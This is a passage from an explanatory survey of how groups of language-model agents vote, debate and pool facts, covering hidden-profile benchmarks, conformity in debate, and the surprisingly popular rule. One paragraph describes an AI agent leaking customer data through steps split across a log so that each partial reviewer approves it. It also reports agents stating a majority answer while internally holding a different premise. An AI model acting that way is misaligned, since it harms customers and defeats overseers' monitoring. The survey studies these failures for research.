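| 7 | 5 | 1.7% | 2.3% |

They conclude that larger groups do worse. But performance doesn't fall steadily as groups grow, and each of the three largest sizes was tested on only five tasks, which differ from those given to smaller groups. Larger groups also have to share more facts, because each agent holds one that the group needs. If each fact had an independent 80% chance of being mentioned, all of them would be mentioned 51% of the time with three agents but only 21% of the time with seven. Adding agents might do less harm if the number of necessary facts stayed the same.

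Twenty-four groups of four people attempted the three handwritten tasks in a 15-minute online chat. When the facts were split among a group's members, 12.5% of people were right before discussion and 38.5% afterwards. With all the facts, 60.4% were right. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 0.8% to 23.3% with discussion, and was 73.3% with all the facts. Discussion closed about half of the gap between the pre-discussion and all-facts scores for people, and about a third of it for GPT-4.1, even though the model was more accurate than people with all the facts.

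People do not always pool facts better than AI agents. In a later test on three tasks, four copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 88.9% accuracy. Some groups in that test included agents instructed to oppose the others. One such agent in a group of four raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2% but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%. In the pilot-hiring groups, by contrast, members really disagreed rather than objecting on instruction.

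### Drawing out facts before the vote

Li and colleagues also tried a simple two-stage procedure. In the first stage, which lasts two rounds, each agent shares one or two relevant facts and gives one reason why the leading option might be wrong. In the second, each agent summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty, then votes. On the 18 sampled tasks, this procedure raised GPT-4.1 from 3.7% to 80.0%, Gemini 2.5 Flash from 17.3% to 72.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite from 4.3% to 74.3%.

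The true gain may be smaller, because with ordinary discussion the two Gemini models had scored 55.0% and 39.4% on the full benchmark, far above their starting points on this sample. The procedure also suits these tasks unusually well. GPT-4.1 wrote them under instructions to include private facts that rule out the misleading option, and asking for reasons against the leading option draws out those facts. On ordinary questions the leading option is often right, and the same request could produce weak objections that lead the group to a wrong answer. HiddenBench has no such questions, so it cannot measure that harm.

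In *Consilience*, Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) put a separate program in charge of the discussion. After each message, every agent reports how likely it thinks each answer is. The program combines these reports with an estimate of whether the message added anything new, then chooses the next step. It can ask an agent to challenge the leading answer, explain a disagreement, offer a new fact or share the most informative facts it has. Requests for facts go to the agent that has spoken least, and challenges go to the agent whose view differs most from the group's.

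Across 12 models on HiddenBench, a version that followed simple fixed rules was right 83% of the time. Groups whose agents just took turns were right 26% of the time, and groups in which every agent had all the facts but did not discuss them were right about 70% of the time. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the newest models in the study, scored 43.1% when its agents took turns, 95.4% when they had all the facts, and 100% with the rule-based version. Neither *Consilience* nor the original HiddenBench study tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may need less help.

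The program also tries the alternatives to each step and rejects a step that scores too far below the best one. Babu and colleagues prove a statistical guarantee for this check, but it covers the program's own score for the discussion, not whether the final answer is right. The check seems to add little, because the same rules without it averaged 82% on the same models. Asking the quieter agents for facts mattered more, and removing that type of request lowered accuracy more than removing any other.

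A plurality vote still produces the final answer in this system. Once the agents have stated the decisive facts, most of them vote correctly, so an ordinary count is enough to select the right answer.

AI has so far been less successful at helping people with hidden profiles. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 281 groups of five people and registered their main analysis in advance. Each group had ten minutes to choose one of three invented cities to host a sporting event. Some groups had no help, some saw a message encouraging them to share what they knew, some had a human facilitator, and some had GPT-4o as facilitator. The facilitators did not know the facts about the cities, but made sure everyone contributed and tracked the pros and cons.

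Groups with GPT-4o mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups without help. Every member contributed a new fact in 61% of the groups with GPT-4o, compared with 39% of the unassisted groups. But only 23% of the groups with GPT-4o chose the best city, compared with 31% of the unassisted groups. This difference could easily be due to chance, and with about 70 groups in each condition, the trial could also have missed a modest benefit.

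Alsobay and colleagues then calculated which city each group would have chosen if it had simply added up the good and bad points it mentioned. The best city would have won in 60% of the unassisted groups and 63% of the groups with GPT-4o. Many groups had therefore mentioned enough facts to identify the best city but still chose another. Their choices followed the facts about the misleading favourite more closely than the facts about the best city, as one would expect if people cling to a first preference.

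### Which AI panels face this problem

Most of the voting systems described so far cannot produce a hidden profile from their inputs, because every voter receives the same ones. In self-consistency, every sample starts from the same prompt, and the judges on Verga and colleagues' panel all saw the same material. Voters may still find different things in the same inputs, as the eight passes of the first Bugbot did. But a pass that found a bug had enough evidence to report it, so it could have been a correct minority.

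Judges may each hold only part of the evidence when they have different tools, documents or parts of a long record. Suppose four reviewers each check a quarter of an AI agent's log. One sees the agent copy customer records into a temporary file. Another sees it send a temporary file to an outside server. Each step is routine on its own, so all four reviewers approve the log, but together the steps show a data leak. Lowering the number of objections needed to stop the agent would not help, because nobody objects.

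Different inputs do not always create a hidden profile. In another of Stasser and Titus's examples, there are seven points for A and four for B, and each of three members knows three points for A and two for B. All three correctly choose A because each member's share leans the same way as the whole. If a system divides many pieces of evidence among its judges at random, their shares will often be representative too. The risk of a hidden profile is greater when all the judges read the same misleading summary and the details that contradict it are spread across their separate sources, or when the crucial facts make sense only in combination, as in the log.

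AI systems can often avoid the problem more easily than human groups, because a program can copy every judge's documents and tool results to all the others before they vote. It can also give everything to a single model, which on HiddenBench was far more accurate than an ordinary discussion. But a model can overlook facts in a long input. On a second set of tasks, about planning group trips, Babu and colleagues found that agents with all the facts and no discussion were right 36.6% of the time, compared with 49.8% for agents that had only some of the facts and took turns talking.

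## What discussion does to a correct minority

In a hidden profile, nobody starts with enough evidence for the right answer. Suppose instead that five agents have read the same material and one has the right answer. If they read one another's answers before voting, the lone agent may persuade the others, or it may drop its answer, in which case the final count won't show that anyone disagreed.

An agent can change its answer because an argument exposed its mistake, because most other agents answered differently, or because its answer was unstable and would have changed if it had been asked again. Only a good argument favors a correct answer regardless of how many agents hold it. A debate transcript rarely shows which of these happened, so the most useful experiments also ask agents to reconsider without showing them what other agents said.

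### Why debate may not help on average

Choi and colleagues, who found that a plain vote did better than debate, offered a mathematical explanation. In their model, each agent has a weight for every possible answer and gives an answer with a probability proportional to that answer's weight. After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's weight for each vote it received from the group, including the agent's own.

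Suppose five identical agents each start with a weight of 2 on the right answer and 3 on a wrong one, so each is right 40% of the time. On average, two of the five answers will be right. When each agent adds the counts of right and wrong answers to its weights, they become 4 and 6 on average, and the chance of a right answer is still 40% on average. This chance is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its current value.

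The proof assumes that agents update by counting answers, so an argument has no effect beyond the vote that comes with it. It also assumes that the agents whose answers an agent reads are, on average, exactly as likely to be right as that agent.

An individual debate can still raise or lower each agent's chance of being right, though the gains and losses cancel out over many debates. In this example, the chance rises to 60% next time if four of the five agents are right, and falls to 30% if only one is.

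Discussion can also make the vote less accurate even when individual accuracy stays the same. If five independent agents are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68.3% of the time. If discussion always brings all five to the same answer, and each is still right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 60% of the time.

The experiments mostly fit this account. With Llama-3.1-8B, a single agent averaged 62.0% over the seven benchmarks, a vote among five agents averaged 72.4%, and the best form of debate averaged 69.9%. The agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round. But on arithmetic, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 81.4% alone to 67.0% after five rounds of debate, which is hard to explain if debate is a neutral process.

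The counting premise fails when agents can check an argument. If one agent produces a counterexample and the others verify it, they can all switch to its answer even though the majority was 4–1 against it. To estimate how much an advantage for correct answers could help, Choi and colleagues used the answer key to stop any agent that gave a right answer from changing it. In five-round debates, this raised Qwen's average from 70.8% to 82.9%. They also tried two rules that need no key. Under one, an agent keeps its answer if it matches the previous round's majority. Under the other, it adopts the majority's answer 30% of the time. Both improved on ordinary debate but reached only about 76%, slightly below the plain vote. Because both rules favor the majority's answer, they work against a correct minority.

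Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, had already given a formal account of how a majority locks in. In their framework, an agent's answer depends on underlying concepts, such as a correct reading of the question or a common misconception. As *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) restates their result, each concept θ contributes to the probability of an agent's next answer in proportion to

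P(answer | θ) × P(question | θ) × P(θ) × Π P(zⱼ | θ),

where the zⱼ are the answers from the previous round. The last factor is the effect of the debate.

Suppose an agent favours the correct reading over a misconception by 4 to 1, and each answer is four times as likely under the concept it matches as under the other. The agent sees its right answer and three wrong ones. The wrong answers multiply the odds of the misconception by 4³ and the right one divides them by 4, so the agent now favours the misconception by 4 to 1. If the three wrong answers all came from one shared mistake, they should count as one answer, and the agent should still favour the correct reading by 4 to 1. Estornell and Liu showed that debate can converge on the majority's opinion when models or their answers are similar. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, found that mixing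 different kinds of agents makes groups less likely to lock into a biased answer.

Debate can leave wrong majorities in place without changing average accuracy, because it leaves right majorities in place too. In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026), the first majority was right on 152 of 200 items and wrong on 48. Debate overturned six of the right majorities and corrected five of the wrong ones. Accuracy fell by only one item, but 43 of the 48 wrong majorities remained.

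### Logic puzzles with checkable arguments

In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) tested debate on logic puzzles, where a correct minority should have a good chance of persuading the majority. Each character in a puzzle is a knight, who always tells the truth, a knave, who always lies, or a spy, who may do either. In one puzzle, Violet says that Rachel is telling the truth, and Olivia says that exactly one of those two is. Violet's statement is true exactly when Rachel's is, so Olivia's statement is false and she cannot be a knight. An agent that notices this should be able to convince two others that answered "knight" for Olivia.

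Teams, usually of three agents, first assigned a role to every character, then discussed the characters one at a time and revised their answers. Agents that started in a correct majority were still right more than 97% of the time. Among agents that started in a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash ended right 34.4% of the time, GPT-5 Mini 30.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as little as 3.6%. Agents in a minority were more likely to keep a correct answer than to correct a wrong one. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards one's first answer, but an agent that had solved the problem may also have had a better reason to keep its answer.

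Debate still raised the agents' average accuracy on whole puzzles, from 35.3% to 77.1% with four characters and from 22.7% to 44.9% with eight. These gains are far from the neutral result of Choi and colleagues' model, as one would expect if agents can judge arguments on their merits. But no agents reworked the puzzles alone, character by character, so some of the gain may come from the extra reasoning rather than from the exchange of arguments.

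Teams also tended to end with higher accuracy on puzzles where they started with no clear majority, perhaps because scattered wrong answers put less pressure on an agent that is right. Showing agents one another's confidence had no significant effect.

### Separating the influence of peers from second thoughts

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) included the missing comparison. Five copies of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions and disagreed on about a fifth of them. Each copy then answered 1,040 of the disputed questions again under three conditions.

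| What the agent saw | Answers changed | Agents right on disputed questions | Majority right on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | – | 36.88% | 76.22% |
| No peers, asked to reconsider | 36.98% | 42.17% | 77.35% |
| Peers' answers | 46.85% | 44.48% | 77.18% |
| Peers' answers and reasoning | 50.56% | 45.87% | 77.35% |

More than a third of the answers changed when models reconsidered them without seeing any peers' answers. Without this condition, those changes would have looked like effects of discussion. Compared with reconsidering alone, the full discussion produced 107 new correct majorities and 107 new incorrect ones, and the whole procedure used 57% more tokens.

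In 3,277 cases, an agent kept its answer when it reconsidered alone. In 960 of these (29.3%), it switched to a peer's answer after seeing the peers' answers without any reasoning. These switches corrected 349 wrong answers, made 295 right answers wrong and replaced 316 wrong answers with other wrong ones. In another 487 cases, an agent kept its answer after seeing the peers' answers and switched only after reading their reasoning. These switches produced slightly more new errors (166) than corrections (146).

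The agents' tendency to follow the majority did some good. Hao and colleagues compared agents that were initially right with agents that were initially wrong, where both had equal support for their first answers. They counted only wrong agents that had at least one correct peer. The wrong agents switched to a right answer 33.1% of the time, and the right agents switched to a wrong one 24.4% of the time.

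But a single correct peer had little influence. In a test with constructed peer answers, an agent was right 5.6% of the time when none of its four peers was right, 14.0% when one was, 61.2% when two were and 89.2% when three were.

Faulty arguments can also be persuasive. Hao and colleagues chose questions on which GPT-4o seemed prone to adopt an error and showed it one peer's wrong answer. It adopted the answer 64.4% of the time when the answer appeared alone, and 87.0% when a plausible but wrong explanation came with it. The newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash adopted wrong answers less often, but the explanation still raised its rate from 20.0% to 37.2%.

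Discussion can remove nearly all disagreement without making a panel more accurate. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven models from different companies judge whether 600 programs were correct, first separately and then over three rounds of debate. On the 291 programs for which every judge gave a readable verdict in every round, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one round. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, and by the last round every wrong verdict was unanimous.

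Most of this convergence did not require arguments. Asking the judges to look again on their own reproduced 79.6% of the rise in unanimity, and showing them the other verdicts without reasoning reproduced 91.5%. Even showing them randomly generated verdicts reproduced 69%. These figures apply to the easier programs, because the judges' replies were more often unreadable on contested ones.

### Agents that give in without being persuaded

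An agent that changes its answer may still have the information behind its old one. Ni and Zou (2026) tested this in *Silent Dissent* with questions that require an unstated intermediate step. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família is located, a model has to identify Spain before it can answer Madrid. After a model had answered correctly, three scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the model answered again.

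As the model began its second answer, Ni and Zou examined it with a Jacobian lens, which translates activity in a model's middle layers into words the model is disposed to produce. They measured how often the original step appeared among the top 100 candidates and subtracted the rate for an unrelated item. A score of 0 means the original step appeared no more often than the unrelated one. The table gives this score for agents that gave in, with their own first answer either visible or hidden.

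| Model | Gave in, answer visible | Gave in, answer hidden | Score, answer visible | Score, answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

So agents can state the majority's answer while still representing a premise of their own. This does not mean they still believe their original answer. The signal remained when the first answer was hidden, so a model can recompute the step from the question and still give a different answer.

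When copies of each model debated freely, Ni and Zou also counted the answers indicated by these internal signals. In all four models, this count was two to eight points less accurate than a count of the stated answers after the first round of discussion.

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, modelled what a group loses when agents hide their disagreement. Let c be the probability that an agent that disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway, and a the probability that it then adopts that answer privately. Let γ be the net rate at which visible dissent moves agents towards the right answer. When almost everyone is wrong, the number of agents that privately hold the right answer is multiplied in each round by about

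1 − ca + (1 − c)γ.

A correct minority grows if this is greater than 1, which requires c to be below

c* = γ / (γ + a).

With γ = 0.6 and a = 0.5, the threshold is 0.55. The correct minority grows by 27% per round if agents hide their disagreement 30% of the time, and shrinks by 28% if they hide it 80% of the time. But if visible dissent leads agents to wrong answers as often as to right ones, both γ and the threshold are zero. Openness then cannot make a correct minority grow, which is consistent with Choi and colleagues' neutral result.

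Mansuri and colleagues tested nine models, mainly on tasks in which each agent held different facts. Each agent gave a public answer and, in response to a separate query, an answer that nobody else would see. On three of four benchmarks, discussion helped less as withholding rose further above the threshold. The pattern was unclear on the fourth, MuSiQue, where agents that saw dissent, on balance, moved away from the right answer.

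The team also replaced the agents' public answers in four models. Using the majority's answer instead removed nearly all the benefit of discussion. Using the agents' private answers helped only GPT-4o-mini. The other three models' public and private answers already matched, so asking them to be honest could change little. Switching off reasoning, or reducing it in models where it could not be switched off, increased the benefit of discussion in all six models tested. With reasoning on, agents were less likely to reconsider an answer because of a minority and tended to share facts that supported their own choice.

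### Changing the discussion

Measures that protect correct dissenters also protect wrong ones. Before discussion, the majority of Shu's judges was right on 65.3% of the programs that split them four to three, so even a minority of three was usually wrong. A dissenter that doesn't give in changes the outcome only if it persuades another model, the split triggers a check, or a later step overturns the majority, as in the method of He and colleagues.

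A sealed first vote records every agent's answer before any agent sees another's. It adds almost no work, because the agents have to answer anyway, and it preserves disagreement that discussion would erase. Shu tested whether that disagreement was useful by running each program on a fifth of its tests and substituting the result for one judge's vote at a time. Before discussion, this corrected the panel's verdict in eight of 2,037 substitutions, involving two programs, but after even one round of discussion it changed no verdicts.

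Before discussion, Shu's judges were unanimous on only a quarter of the 600 programs. Following up every dissent would therefore mean checking about 450 programs, even though the majority was right on 82.2% of all 600. Following up only the 4–3 splits would mean checking 98. A system could instead treat the sealed vote as final, but it would lose the corrections that discussion can produce. In the study of 200 items, this would have preserved six correct majorities that discussion overturned and lost five corrections.

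Another option is to show agents the arguments but not how many others support each answer. None of these experiments tested exactly this, but the effect of bare verdicts in Hao's and Shu's studies suggests that hiding the tally would reduce deference. It would also remove useful information, because an agent that is wrong often benefits from following a correct majority.

Hao and colleagues prompted agents to think independently in the fifth of cases where an agent seemed most likely to copy a peer. Switches from right to wrong answers fell by 1.4 percentage points, but switches from wrong to right also fell, by 2.1 points, with no detectable change in accuracy. When they used the answer key to select only agents that were right and at high risk of giving in, the same kind of prompt raised accuracy by 14.6 points.

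Hiding an agent's own earlier answer is riskier. In Ni and Zou's experiment, doing so made three of the four models give in more often. Keeping the answer visible can help a correct minority hold out, but it may make a wrong minority harder to correct.

A more elaborate approach trains a controller to decide which responses each agent reads. DEAR, which Wu, Song and colleagues (2026) describe in *Group Perspective Matters*, compares the agents' conclusions and reasoning after each round. One small trained program then selects the peers whose responses each agent sees, and another adjusts how random the agent's next answer is. Both learn from whether the group's final answer is right, while the language models stay unchanged.

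With Qwen3-8B, DEAR averaged 72.3% on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 65.2% for majority voting and 65.3% for ordinary debate. On four sets of general and scientific questions, it scored 73.7%, compared with 68.2% for voting and 65.5% for debate. It used about a third as many tokens as ordinary debate but about two and a half times as many as voting. Removing the selection of peers lowered accuracy more than removing any other part.

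DEAR needs training questions with known answers, although it also improved results on benchmarks outside its training set. Its similarity measure cannot distinguish a sound minority argument from an unsound one, and a controller that shields a wrong agent from the majority also prevents the agent from being corrected. The reported gains in final accuracy combine both effects, so they do not show how many correct minorities DEAR preserved or how many wrong ones it kept from being corrected.

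## Choosing the answer that is more popular than predicted

A system can keep voters from conferring and ask each one both to answer the question and to predict how the others will vote. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) proposed choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, which is the one that gets more votes than the voters predicted, even if it loses the vote. The rule requires no answer key and no record of how the voters did on earlier questions, so it could in principle pick a correct minority answer to a question that nobody has asked before.

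### The Philadelphia question

Most people say Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, probably because it is a large and historic city. The capital is Harrisburg. People who know this often realise that most others will get the question wrong.

Prelec and colleagues illustrate the rule with two possible worlds. In the actual world, where Philadelphia is not the capital, 60% of people vote yes. If it were the capital, 90% would. Voters know both figures but not which world they live in, so their predictions fall in between. Someone who thinks there is a 70% chance that Philadelphia is the capital predicts 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 60% = 81% yes votes and 19% no votes. "No" actually gets 40%, about twice what this voter predicted, so the rule selects it as the surprisingly popular answer, which is correct here.

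For a yes-or-no question, let v be the share of voters who say yes and p the average of everyone's predictions of that share. The rule chooses yes if v is greater than p and no if it is smaller. It replaces the usual 50% threshold with the voters' average prediction. An answer that nobody gives can never win, because a share of zero cannot exceed the predicted share. The rule therefore doesn't help in a hidden profile like the earlier one, in which all three members vote for B.

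### Why votes and confidence are not enough

Prelec and colleagues constructed a pair of questions, with invented figures, to show that asking voters how confident they are instead cannot work in general, even if every voter reasons perfectly. The second question is whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | No | Yes |
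| Chance of yes, before private evidence | 7/12 | 1/3 |
| Share voting yes if yes is true | 20/21 | 2/3 |
| Share voting yes if no is true | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Actual share voting yes | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Confidence of no voters | 5/6 | 5/6 |
| Yes share predicted by yes voters | 85.7% | 50.0% |
| Yes share predicted by no voters | 71.4% | 25.0% |
| Average prediction | 81.0% | 41.7% |

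The confidences follow from Bayes' rule. For a yes voter on the Philadelphia question, the confidence is

(7/12 × 20/21) / (7/12 × 20/21 + 5/12 × 2/3) = 2/3.

The votes and confidences are the same for both questions but the right answers are opposite, so any method that uses only votes and confidences must get one of them wrong. Prelec and colleagues prove more generally that, whatever the votes and confidences are, any of the answers could be right.

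The two questions differ in what voters believed before they received their private evidence. On the first, everyone already leaned towards Philadelphia. That shared belief influenced every vote, so the tally counted it repeatedly, as with the shared facts in the hidden profile. The belief shows up in the voters' predictions, since they expected 81% to say yes to Philadelphia and only 42% to say yes to Columbia, while the actual share was 67% each time.

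### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes a very large number of voters who share the same starting beliefs and know how people would vote in each possible world. Each voter has some private evidence, which is independent of the others' evidence given the truth. Voters use Bayes' rule to form their opinions and predictions, and they report both honestly. The proof also assumes that not everyone votes for the right answer.

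Under these premises, the right answer gets more votes in the world where it is right than it would in the other world, because people vote for an answer when their evidence favours it. Every prediction is a mixture of the two vote shares, so no voter predicts more than the actual share for the right answer, and every voter with any doubt predicts less. Let v now be the right answer's actual share, w its share in the other world, and c the average probability that voters give to the right answer. The gap between vote and forecast is then

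v − p = (1 − c)(v − w).

For "no" on the Philadelphia question in the table, this is 0.5 × (0.333 − 0.048) = 0.143, which equals its 33.3% share of the votes minus the forecast of 19.0%.

The rule is fragile when nearly the same share of people would choose an answer whether or not it is right, because v − w in the formula is then close to zero and small errors in the predictions decide the outcome. Some other departures from the premises do little harm. Voters who predict 50% because the task is too hard for them only move the result closer to a majority vote. But if the voters' evidence is misleading, the rule finds the answer that best fits that evidence, which may be wrong.

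When there are more than two options, several can beat their forecasts. Prelec and colleagues then choose the option k with the largest value of

Vₖ = xₖ Σᵢ pₖ(i) / pᵢ(k),

where xₖ is the share of voters who chose k, and pₖ(i) is the share that those voters predict, on average, for option i. The sum works out the share that k would have received on average before anyone knew the truth, and Vₖ is the actual share divided by that figure. For Philadelphia, V is 2.0 for "no" and 0.8 for "yes". This version needs a further premise, that the people who vote for an option believe in it more than anyone else does.

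Voters could manipulate the rule by predicting few votes for the answer they want to win. Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec published in 2004, discourages this by rewarding accurate predictions as well as scoring answers. Each answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its predicted share. With the average predictions in the table, a "no" on Philadelphia scores ln(33.3/19.0) = 0.56 and a "yes" scores -0.19. Under the theory's assumptions, a voter who expects the others to be honest does best by being honest too.

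### Results with people

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items. Three groups judged 50 statements that a state's largest city was its capital. Other people answered 80 trivia questions, dermatologists judged whether 80 skin lesions were malignant, and art professionals and students judged whether each of 90 artworks was worth more than $30,000. Overall, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. On items where voters also rated their confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence.

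In the artwork valuations, the surprisingly popular rule corrected a bias that majority voting exaggerates. Voters all knew that expensive works are rare, so each leaned towards a low price. The average professional had a 30% chance of recognising a $100,000 work as expensive, but a majority of professionals did so only 10% of the time. The rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high valuation from 50% to about 25%.

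The rule reduced errors by 48% on state capitals but by only 14% on trivia. The trivia set contained many wrong majorities, because the team had chosen questions that the majority got wrong about half the time in pilot tests. But for 81% of these questions the average predicted vote share was between 40% and 60%, compared with 22% of the items in the other studies. The rule overturns a majority only if the majority's actual share is above 50% but below the predicted share, so predictions this close to 50% left few majorities it could overturn.

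Later tests on sports and elections found smaller benefits or none. In the corrected results of *Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method to Predict NFL Games* (Lee, Danileiko and Vi, 2018), the rule picked the winner in 170 of 256 American football games, slightly worse than a plain majority of the same self-described experts. In one game, 22% of them picked the Cleveland Browns and they predicted on average that 20% would, so the rule chose the Browns against a 78% majority, and the Browns lost. Only 12 to 33 such experts took part each week, so one vote changed the percentage by more than the two-point gap that decided this prediction.

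Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020) ran three preregistered tests for *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*

| Events | Voters | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| 216 football games | All students | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| | Top scorers on a football quiz | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| 110 US election races | All participants | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| | Self-described experts | 77.3% | 71.8% |
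| | Top scorers on a politics quiz | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| 465 basketball games | Knowledgeable fans and students | 65.9% | 67.3% |

The rule did best among people who had shown that they knew the subject, but by margins of only 2.5 football games, 3.5 races and 6.5 basketball games. Rutchick and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. The formula for the gap suggests why future events are harder for the rule. Nobody knows who will win on Sunday in the way that some people know Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania, so the vote would look much the same whichever team was about to win.

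Voters' predictions about one another can still help combine probability forecasts. Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020) used them this way in *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*, and their method outperformed existing methods on 500 two-option problems.

### Asking language models to predict the vote

*Machine Truth Serum* (2019) adapted the idea to machine-learning classifiers. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) tested it on five open-weight language models: Gemma-3-4B, two sizes of GPT-oss and two of Qwen. The test used 100 factual questions from BoolQ, 100 common-sense judgments from Com2Sense, 35 expert-level questions from the Humanity's Last Exam benchmark, and 100 questions about events after the models' training data ended. All had two possible answers.

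The team sampled each model 25 times per question at each of two randomness settings. In separate prompts, they asked for an answer, an answer with a confidence rating, and the percentage of language models that would say yes. They compared five rules: a majority vote, the single most confident answer, votes weighted by confidence, votes weighted by predicted popularity, and the surprisingly popular answer. They applied each rule to each model alone and to all five models together, which gave 125 votes per question.

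No rule consistently beat the others or a single sample. At the higher randomness setting, the surprisingly popular rule scored higher than the majority vote in nine of the 19 combinations of model and benchmark with separate results, lower in nine and the same in one, and the differences were within the margin of error. On the questions about later events, every rule performed at about chance.

The Com2Sense figures deserve little weight. Single samples from GPT-oss-20B were right 62.5% of the time, but the model's majority answer was right only 38.9% of the time. Voting can lower accuracy that much only if wrong answers win narrowly on many questions. Yet across the models, the majority answer on this benchmark changed between the two randomness settings in only 1.5% of cases, surprisingly few for such close votes. Some of the answers may have been misread or miscounted.

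The single-model tests also fit the theory poorly. The prompt asked about language models in general, but the votes came from one model. Suppose a model answers yes in 24 of 25 samples and predicts that 80% of language models will answer yes. "Yes" is then more popular than predicted, whether or not it is right, because samples from one model agree with each other more than different models do. Repeated samples also lack the private evidence that the theory requires, since they all start from the same question and the same weights. The 125-vote test fits better, but it still has only five separate sources of knowledge.

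Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that the models predicted vote shares much better than they judged their own accuracy. Predicting votes well does not help the surprisingly popular rule, which works only if voters underestimate support for the right answer. If every voter predicted the vote perfectly, no answer would get more votes than predicted.

The team blames correlated errors, but correlation alone does not establish its conclusion that such errors prevent any rule based on agreement, confidence or predicted popularity from reliably finding the truth. Most people who get the Philadelphia question wrong make the same mistake for the same reason, and the rule was designed for that situation. It also needs some voters who know better and a forecast of the majority's share that is higher than the actual share. That combination was rare in these experiments.

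### The reversed rule on 35 exam questions

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also reversed the rule, as a diagnostic rather than a proposed method, choosing whichever answer was *not* surprisingly popular. The reversed rule was right 80% of the time on the 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. They take this as evidence that the original signal pointed away from the truth on this benchmark.

How the questions were selected explains much of this result. The makers of Humanity's Last Exam tested candidate questions on leading models and rejected those the models answered correctly. A yes-or-no question therefore stayed in when the models chose the wrong answer, and other models trained in similar ways are likely to choose it too. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues report an accuracy of 5.7% on these questions, or two out of 35, while coin tosses would get about half right.

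The majority vote was right 5.7% of the time, so simply reversing it would have given an accuracy of 94.3%, beating the reversed rule by five questions. If the reversed rule was right on 28 questions, the original rule was right on seven, slightly better than the majority's two. An appendix to the study reports large gains for the original rule on this benchmark, but among the single models it clearly improved on the majority only for the largest Qwen, from 20.2% to 25.4%.

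On questions chosen because models fail them, any rule that mostly follows the models will seem to favor wrong answers. Doing the opposite of what the rule says on ordinary questions would require first knowing that the models were usually wrong.

### Agreement on random strings

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested whether models agree only because they have learned the same facts. They wrote 10,000 prompts, each containing a random sequence of 32 characters and an instruction to choose A, B, C or D. No choice was correct, so shared knowledge could not explain any agreement. Some pairs of models still agreed more often than chance, with a Cohen's kappa as high as 0.35. The pattern was similar at both randomness settings tested, 0 and 1.

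To produce this result, the models must have tended to choose the same letter for the same strings. A shared preference for one letter could not explain it, because kappa already accounts for how often each model picks each letter. The models might, for example, respond in similar ways to letters that appear in the string, though the study did not test this.

The team attributes the agreement to biases in the models' weights that do not depend on shared knowledge. The test supports this, but similar training text could have produced the biases. The test also doesn't show how much the biases matter on real questions, where the content of the question usually influences the answer far more. They probably matter most when models are guessing, and matching guesses can outvote a model that has the correct answer.

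### Bayesian truth serum for code review

In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, Shuo Liu applied the same idea to four language models that judged 871 code-review items. Every version of Bayesian truth serum was about one percentage point less accurate than a majority vote, and the surprisingly popular rule was also less accurate. A smaller test on 150 general-knowledge and science questions showed the same pattern.

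The gap is small but statistically significant, with a reported p-value of 0.0078 for the surprisingly popular rule. An exact test gives this value if the rule turns eight right verdicts wrong and corrects no wrong ones. Eight verdicts are 0.9% of the items, which fits the reported gap.

The proof behind this rule assumes a huge crowd, and four voters are very few by comparison. If a panel predicts 85% agreement with the majority on average and then splits 3–1, the dissenter's answer has 25% of the votes instead of the predicted 15%, so the rule chooses it whether it is right or wrong. Accurate reviewers usually do agree, so they have good reason to predict high agreement, and the rule may then treat one reviewer's ordinary mistake as knowledge the others lack.

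Liu gives other reasons for the failure: the models share training data, they don't act strategically, and their stated confidence is itself sampled text. The lack of strategic behavior matters less than the other two, because the surprisingly popular rule doesn't depend on strategic voters. Without strategic behavior, there is just no need for a system that rewards honesty.

The scores were more useful as a measure of confidence. A well-calibrated system is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. Every version of Bayesian truth serum had a calibration error 21% to 32% lower than that of the majority vote. According to Liu, this is because the method pulls extreme confidence towards the middle, which reduces overconfidence but also lowers accuracy somewhat. A system could therefore keep the majority's answer and use the predictions only to decide how much to trust it.

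### Predictions estimated from past answers

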